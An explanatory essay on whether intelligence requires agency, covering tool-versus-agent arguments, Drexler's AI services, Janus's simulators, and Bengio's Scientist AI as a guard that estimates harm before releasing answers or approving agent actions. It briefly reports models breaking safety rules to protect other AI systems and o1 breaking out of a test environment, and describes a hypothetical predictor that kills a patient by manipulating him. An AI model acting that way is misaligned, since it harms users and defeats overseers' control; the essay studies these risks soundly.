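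A language model can do a huge number of calculations at once but only a limited number in sequence before it produces the next word. The post proposes that a model is a vast collection of small circuits that can use one another's results but are each too shallow for long planning. *Circuits in Superposition 2* explains how a network can perform more computations than it has neurons, which is called "computation in superposition", so there could be more circuits than neurons. The post's guess, which it calls extremely speculative, is that a model with a trillion weights has fewer than a quadrillion circuits.

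On this view, most of the optimization is amortized. Training selected the circuits, and the finished model picks the ones that suit the problem. The main evidence is the writer's impression that language models try one strategy after another and seldom use the details of a failure to construct a better one. This is weaker evidence than probing or editing the network would give, because a system that searched badly might behave the same way.

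*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) proposes a version that concerns only behaviour, in which a language model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contains sufficiently similar tasks. A model should therefore be much better at chess than at "chmess", a variant with slightly different rules, while a typical person would be only somewhat better. The theory also allows a model to do an unfamiliar task by dividing it into familiar ones, which makes the theory hard to refute. For example, GPT-6 Astra did well on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, but a defender could say the games had familiar parts.

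Readers of the forum post raised several objections:

- People also rely heavily on habits and have a small short-term memory, yet they manage to plan.
- The writer thought that passing on only one word at a time, or about ten bits, would make searching difficult. But a model can also draw on its internal activity at earlier words, which holds much more information.
- Shallow circuits can carry out any program if there are enough of them in the right arrangement, just as simple logic gates can. They could also hold a world model between them.

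One reader suggested why training might produce narrower abilities than natural selection did. A mutation succeeds or fails over a whole lifetime, so selection favours abilities that help in many situations, while training adjusts weights to do better on individual examples. Another reader replied that most animals have fairly narrow abilities too, and that human brains are an exception.

Written reasoning is the most serious problem for the post's argument. A model that writes out several approaches, checks them and drops the ones that fail is searching, even if it does no search in choosing each word. The lookup-table description could therefore be right about a single step of a language model but wrong about the system that uses those steps to solve a problem. The writer concedes that long chains of reasoning might make the argument irrelevant. The name "lookup table" is also misleading,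 because these circuits can combine to handle inputs that nobody stored, whereas Block's table needs an entry for every conversation.

### Whether agency is likely to emerge

*Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (Kapelko, 2026) argues that agency is likely to appear spontaneously when engineers train large models. The preprint defines an agent as something that sustains itself through a balance of curiosity and empowerment. A curious agent seeks out situations it predicts badly, to learn from them. An agent's empowerment is how much control its actions give it over what happens next. Someone in a hallway with four unlocked doors to different rooms has 2 bits of empowerment, because she can choose any of four outcomes. If all the doors are locked, she has none.

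Kapelko combines these in a function that an agent is supposed to minimize:

A = α × curiosity + β × empowerment + γ × other goals

If β were positive, minimizing this would reduce an agent's control over its surroundings, so β would have to be negative. Kapelko supports the definition by showing that six goals useful for many purposes, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, can be described as curiosity or empowerment. This makes the definition plausible, but it doesn't show that every agent must have these two drives.

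The preprint also estimates how rare agentic functions are. If a function has n values between 0 and M, and each must be within ε of the ideal agent's, the share of functions that qualify is about:

(2ε / M)ⁿ

Kapelko uses ε = 10⁻³⁶⁰, so the share is effectively zero. This is weak evidence about agency in particular, because functions close to any other chosen function would be just as rare. Kapelko also attributes the result mainly to the size of the space.

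The argument that agency will emerge anyway depends on A being smooth and convex. A convex function is shaped like a bowl, so a procedure that keeps moving downhill can't get stuck in a dip above the lowest level. Kapelko says that the preprint has already shown A to be convex, but the earlier argument covers only smoothness. That argument is doubtful too, because empowerment involves taking a maximum, and the maximum of smooth functions can have a corner, as the larger of x and −x does at zero. The results about fast training also require A to be convex in the network's weights, which are what training changes, and the objectives used to train deep networks generally aren't.

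Even if A were convex in the weights, this would show only that engineers could quickly train a network to minimize A. They usually train networks for other objectives, such as predicting text or winning a game. To support its conclusion, the preprint would need evidence that training for these objectives also tends to produce curiosity and empowerment, and it provides none.

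## Whether a system can be intelligent without being an agent

Even if training sometimes produces agents, engineers might be able to build something intelligent that isn't one. People who say that intelligence must bring agency with it may mean that the definition of intelligence includes agency, that mathematics rules out intelligent systems that aren't agents, or that competition will push people to replace such systems with agents.

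Intelligence requires goals under Yudkowsky's definition, but not under Hendrycks and colleagues', which is a profile of human abilities. No experiment can show which definition is right, but choosing one doesn't settle what effects competition will have or what a system can learn without acting.

### Intelligence as a set of services

Safety researchers have often pictured advanced AI as a single mind with goals. Drexler (*Reframing Superintelligence*, 2019) thinks they took this picture from an idealized model of human decision makers, and he proposes looking at the tasks AI systems perform instead. One system might translate, another might design aircraft parts, and others might interpret people's requests, build new systems to meet them and test the results. He calls the collection comprehensive AI services. It would be generally intelligent because it could keep adding services for new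 tasks.

Drexler's main example is translation. A translation system receives a text and returns a translation, which ends the task. Translating a chemistry textbook well may take a deep knowledge of chemistry, and translating a novel may take a knowledge of psychology. But if developers train the system for quality and efficiency, it will use this knowledge only to translate, because its training doesn't reward it for what readers later do with the book.

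He also separates learning from doing. A person learns on the job, but self-driving cars can send their records to a central developer, which combines millions of miles of experience and sends back better software, so the cars themselves don't need to learn. AI research also consists of separate tasks, such as designing a network and testing it. If AI systems take over these tasks one by one, progress could speed up greatly without any system that rewrites itself.

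Drexler claims that general ability doesn't need an agent with broad, long-term goals at its centre. He still counts stable, task-focused agents among the things that services could build, and *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes a later statement in which he takes for granted that concerns about agents are important.

A critic could ask whether the whole collection of services is itself an agent. Drexler answers that a group of rational agents need not maximize any single utility function, much as the two co-owners of the Fabergé egg didn't. So the collection need not be an agent, but it might still become one, and Drexler lists the conditions for avoiding emergent agent-like behaviour as a subject for further study.

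### Imitating agents

A translator is a limited kind of intelligence, but a system that predicts text of every kind has to cover whatever people write about, including their plans. The pseudonymous writer Janus argues in the essay "Simulators" that language models fit none of the designs that safety researchers debated in the 2010s. The blog Astral Codex Ten points out that the essay appeared in September 2022, just before ChatGPT, when people were more used to seeing a model simply continue whatever text they gave it.

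Janus compares such a model to the laws of physics, which determine how people and rocks move but don't have the people's goals. Similarly, a model can continue a story about a general by writing a clever plan to capture a city. If the next chapter follows the defenders, the model will write an equally clever plan for them. A good predictor of chess games also has to predict a beginner's blunders, which a program trying to win would avoid.

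Training on text does little to teach a model to influence its input, because the model predicts the next word of texts that already exist, and its predictions don't change the texts it is given later. After training, people make the model's output affect its later input by feeding that output back into it.

This is a good argument about models trained only to predict text, but developers now usually train them further, often by rewarding answers that human raters like. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, point out that this rewards outputs for their effects on people. They also worry more than Janus about imitation itself, because a model that learns from human writing may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that this could explain why some models have broken safety rules to protect other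 AI systems, even though doing so didn't help their users. And if a program carries out a character's harmful plan, the harm is the same whether the goal belonged to the character or to the network.

### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose Scientist AI, a system that would explain human behaviour without imitating it. One part generates theories to explain data, and the other uses those theories to give probabilistic answers to questions. The system could help scientists, check the actions that AI agents propose, and help researchers design more capable AI safely.

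The 2026 paper describes how to train the part that answers questions, which it calls the Predictor. The first step is to separate what people claim from what is true. A press release about a new drug would enter the data as "the company claimed on this date that the drug works". Whether the drug works would remain an unknown for the Predictor to estimate.

Suppose 10% of such drugs work, and companies claim success for 90% of the drugs that work and 60% of those that don't. Bayes' rule then gives:

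P(works | claim) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 0.14

A model that imitates press releases would write that the drug works. The Predictor should answer that there is a 14% chance.

The next step is to train the Predictor to match the probabilities that a fixed set of data supports. Developers must never reward it for what happens after people read its answers. Otherwise, a system that forecasts elections might earn more reward by making the results easier to predict, for example by discouraging one side's voters. As a further precaution, the 2025 paper suggests asking for predictions about an imagined world in which the system doesn't exist or has no influence.

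For harder questions, a component called the Explainer generates intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof, and the Predictor estimates how likely each is to be true. This resembles a search for explanations rather than for ways to change the world. If Scientist AI works, it would be an intelligent system that optimizes something without being an agent in the usual sense.

Ordinary software would then decide what to do with the Predictor's answers. Before releasing one, it would ask the Predictor how likely a specified harm is if it releases the answer (p₁) and if it withholds it (p₀), and compare the two:

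excess log-odds = ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀))

If releasing an answer raises the chance of harm from 0.1% to 1%, the result is about 2.3. The software would withhold the answer if the result was above a threshold people had set. It could check an agent's actions in the same way. In an example from *AI Safety*, an agent proposes to install a software patch and the Predictor forecasts the consequences, while separate checks and controls remain in place.

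Bengio and colleagues also prove that, given certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. A Predictor would let a catastrophic plan through only if it underestimated harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that such coordinated errors are rare among the Predictors that training could start from, and that nothing in training rewards them. As a rough illustration, if a plan needed 40 particular answers to be wrong, and each was independently wrong one time in ten, it would succeed once in 10⁴⁰ attempts. But a trained network's mistakes often share a cause, such as a gap in its data, so the proof depends heavily on whether dangerous patterns of error are that rare.

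The proof doesn't cover misuse, or honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. The paper gives requirements for separating claims from facts, but no finished algorithm. It therefore makes a careful case for a design, but it can't show that a Predictor built this way would be as capable as the agents it is supposed to check.

### Asking for a cure

Suppose a hospital asks a predictor how to cure a disease. A goal can come from the model, the request, or software that acts on the answers in a loop. One way to find the source is to ask what someone would have to change to give the system a different goal.

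| Location of the goal | Example | How to change the goal |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Training rewarded answers that got doctors to act | Retrain the model |
| The request | "Find the plan that cures the most patients" | Rewrite the request |
| The loop | Software orders laboratory tests until a treatment works | Edit or stop the software |

A goal is hardest to notice when it is in the model. The forum post *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”* describes a hypothetical system that chooses its report by predicting how the reader will react. It tells the patient to expect an agonizing death, and the patient's reaction to the news is fatal, which eliminates the disease at no cost. The writer thinks a tool would work out the answer separately from how to present it. Drexler similarly holds that developers can optimize advice without optimizing it to win acceptance,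 though he acknowledges that competition may favour systems whose messages are "perversely appealing".

How much a goal in a request matters depends on which answers the request allows. "How likely is compound 17 to cure the disease?" contains no goal. "Which of these 10,000 compounds is most likely to cure it?" is a request for the best option, but the answer can only be a compound. "What plan would cure the most patients by next year?" is also a request for the best option, and the answer could involve hiring people, moving money or running new software.

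A language model with no goal can be part of a system that pursues one. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) describes a basic language model as something that turns prompts into responses and retains nothing from one prompt to the next. An agent puts such a model into a continuing loop of perceiving, reasoning and acting. If the hospital's software sends each suggestion to a laboratory, reads the result and prompts the model again, the whole system pursues a cure, even though its most intelligent part may still be a predictor with no goal.

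Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes a similar distinction from Holden Karnofsky, who popularized the idea of "tool AI". Both a tool and an agent can calculate which action would score best, but a tool only displays the result, while an agent carries it out. Google Maps is a tool in this sense because it shows a route but doesn't drive the car. The distinction is less clear when the plan has to change along the way. If a doctor reports a patient's condition to a tool every morning and follows its new advice, each day's advice affects the condition on which the next day's advice is based.

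### Plans that create agents

In Veedrac's essay *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, a user asks a text predictor for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow. The predictor has no wants and no memory, and can manage only about ten seconds' worth of human thought at a time. It suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, it replies with a short program that would:

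1. ask the predictor for a list of ideas
2. ask the predictor for code to carry out each idea
3. run the code

The predictor had learned to give good answers, and a program that tries many ideas is a good answer, so it could produce one without having the goal of becoming an agent. If the user ran the program, further copies of the predictor might detect that they were poorly coordinated and write software to fix this, and the whole system might eventually become a powerful agent. Forbidding the program to call the predictor wouldn't help much, because the program could call a different model.

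*Tools want to become agents* reaches a similar conclusion more directly. The best plan makes good use of everything the user controls, including the AI itself, which is one of the most useful of those things. A plan to cure the most patients might therefore include letting the AI run the laboratories.

Veedrac's story assumes that the predictor is intelligent before anyone runs the program, so it can't show that intelligence requires agency. It does support the claim that people can easily turn a non-agent into an agent, perhaps by accident. The story also depends on the predictor aiming for good answers. A model that only predicted text would write whatever people usually write, but the developers in the story had tuned the model to be helpful, and the prompt described it as smart.

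One reader objected that most highly optimized answers are harmless, such as an extremely precise measurement of a piece of wood. Veedrac replied that the measurement is safe because so few kinds of answer are possible. The same is true when the hospital asks for one of 10,000 compounds. The hospital can avoid much of the danger by asking narrow questions, but it will then miss any cure that only a broad plan would find.

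### Choosing what to learn from

Gwern argues that passive systems will also be less intelligent than agents, because agents can choose which data to study, how long to think and which experiments to run. Suppose researchers want to find the dose at which a drug becomes toxic, and divide the possible doses into 1,024 equal steps. They need 1,023 tests to be sure of finding the right step if they have to choose them all in advance, but ten are enough if they can see each result before choosing the next test, because they can halve the remaining range every time.

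Passive data may also leave out the most important examples. A robot arm that moves at random will almost never grip an object, so records of its movements contain hardly any successes to learn from. An agent can repeat and improve the movements that nearly worked. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human players, but it became superhuman only after playing against itself, which exposed it to positions that never occurred in the human games.

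These are real advantages, but they don't all require much agency. The halving rule fits in a few lines of code and has no goal concerning the drug. A system that chooses its training examples also needs far less freedom to act than one that spends a hospital's money. Gwern even counts a network as taking actions when it gives more attention to one part of a sentence than another. If that is enough for agency, nearly every modern network is an agent, and the claim that intelligence requires agency becomes true mostly by definition.

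A passive predictor can even help to choose experiments. Bengio and colleagues say that probabilistic predictions can be turned into experimental designs without a reward-seeking agent. One standard method is to estimate how much each test would reveal. If the possible explanations each imply a definite yes or no, and the predictor gives "yes" a probability of p, the test is expected to provide:

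information in bits = −p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A test with a 50% chance of "yes" provides 1 bit of information, and one with a 99% chance provides only 0.08 bits on average. Simple software can rank tests by this measure, and a scientist can decide which to run. Together they have much of the advantage that Gwern attributes to agents.

Gwern also gives a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can choose to do nothing except answer questions, so it can always copy the tool. As Gwern acknowledges, this assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and can wait long enough for exploration to improve its results. Even then, the best tool could be as good as the best agent, and the proof doesn't show that a tool can't be intelligent.

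Mathematics therefore gives little support to the claim that intelligence must involve agency. The theorems about world models show that pursuing goals competently requires knowledge, but not that having knowledge requires pursuing goals. Solomonoff induction is a well-defined ideal predictor that never chooses an action, so no theorem can rule out intelligent non-agents in general unless the definition of intelligence already requires action. But Solomonoff induction needs unlimited computing power, and a theorem might still show that predictors with limited resources must choose what to compute and observe.

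### Whether thinking requires acting

Some researchers go further than Gwern and hold that cognition is inseparable from action. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes this view and the biology behind it. Even a single bacterium connects sensing to movement. Nervous systems evolved to control behaviour and improved at prediction because it helped with control. Engineers develop language models in the opposite order, first training them to predict text and only later connecting them to tools.

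The strongest reason to think this order matters is that records of what happened can be misleading about what an action would do. Suppose a hospital gives a drug mostly to its sickest patients.

| Patients | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 40 of 80 (50%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Mildly ill | 18 of 20 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| All | 58 of 100 (58%) | 72 of 100 (72%) |

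The drug helps both groups, but patients who take it recover less often overall. If the records don't include how ill each patient was, a predictor will correctly forecast worse outcomes for treated patients, and may wrongly infer that the drug is harmful. Doctors could find out whether it is by giving the drug to patients at random.

This means someone has to act, but not necessarily the predictor. The predictor can read about trials that doctors have already run, and human writing contains the results of many other actions. A defender of the inseparability view can reply that these records seldom cover the exact situation in which a system will have to act. Small errors also add up. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time, and can't recover from mistakes, will complete a 100-step procedure only about 37% of the time.

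*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* uses "Cartesian cut" to mean the boundary between a trained predictor and the software that gives it memory, runs its tools and decides when to stop. Everything that crosses this boundary must be text or other symbols. This lets engineers inspect and restrict what the system does, but it can leave out information the predictor needs. Small changes in the software can also greatly change the results, as with GPT-6 Astra's two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3.

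The paper compares three ways to build such systems. Services like Scientist AI leave control with people, today's typical AI agents divide it between the model and the surrounding software, and more integrated agents learn most of the control themselves. The integrated agents may recover better from surprises but are harder to oversee. The paper leaves open whether keeping control outside the model limits a system's ability. If thinking partly consists in acting, a pure predictor can't think by definition, but if acting only helps a system learn, we need experiments to find out how far a predictor can get without it.

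### Pressure from competition

Gwern's economic argument doesn't depend on any of this. People want to arrive somewhere more than they want good directions, and they want a cure more than a report about one. A person who approves each step also limits how much faster a process can get:

maximum speed-up = 1 / (share of the time that the person takes)

If human approval accounts for half the delay in a stock trade, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed. A rival who removes the approval step has no such limit. People may also stop adding anything useful. In chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers, the humans once improved the play by choosing among the computers' suggestions. Gwern says that from around 2007, the humans' mistakes increasingly decided the games, including simple slips like clicking on the wrong square.

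*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an If Anyone Builds It piece that accompanies a book on the dangers of AI, adds that AI companies are deliberately building agents because customers want them. It also claims that training AI systems to be more effective tends to make them more driven. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of a test environment to fix a faulty test. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* predicts that models will take over more of the control now handled by the surrounding software, because developers increasingly train them on the results of using tools. It expects outside oversight to weaken unless people deliberately resist this shift.

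Drexler thinks the pressure to build agents is more limited. He argues that if services can already build whatever people ask for, a general agent that changes itself adds risk and little value. He also thinks competition gives people little reason to hand over strategic decisions, which they make far less often than routine ones. But even if he is right about what most people need, someone could still build such an agent. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* suggests that once people can build well-behaved AI, they could probably use the same methods to build badly behaved agents.

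The pressure also differs between tasks. In stock trading, a moment's delay can cost the whole profit. But if a clinical trial takes five years and a committee spends one month reviewing the plan, removing the committee shortens the process by less than 2%. A hospital would gain little speed by replacing its predictor and committee with an agent, unless the agent could also shorten the trial.
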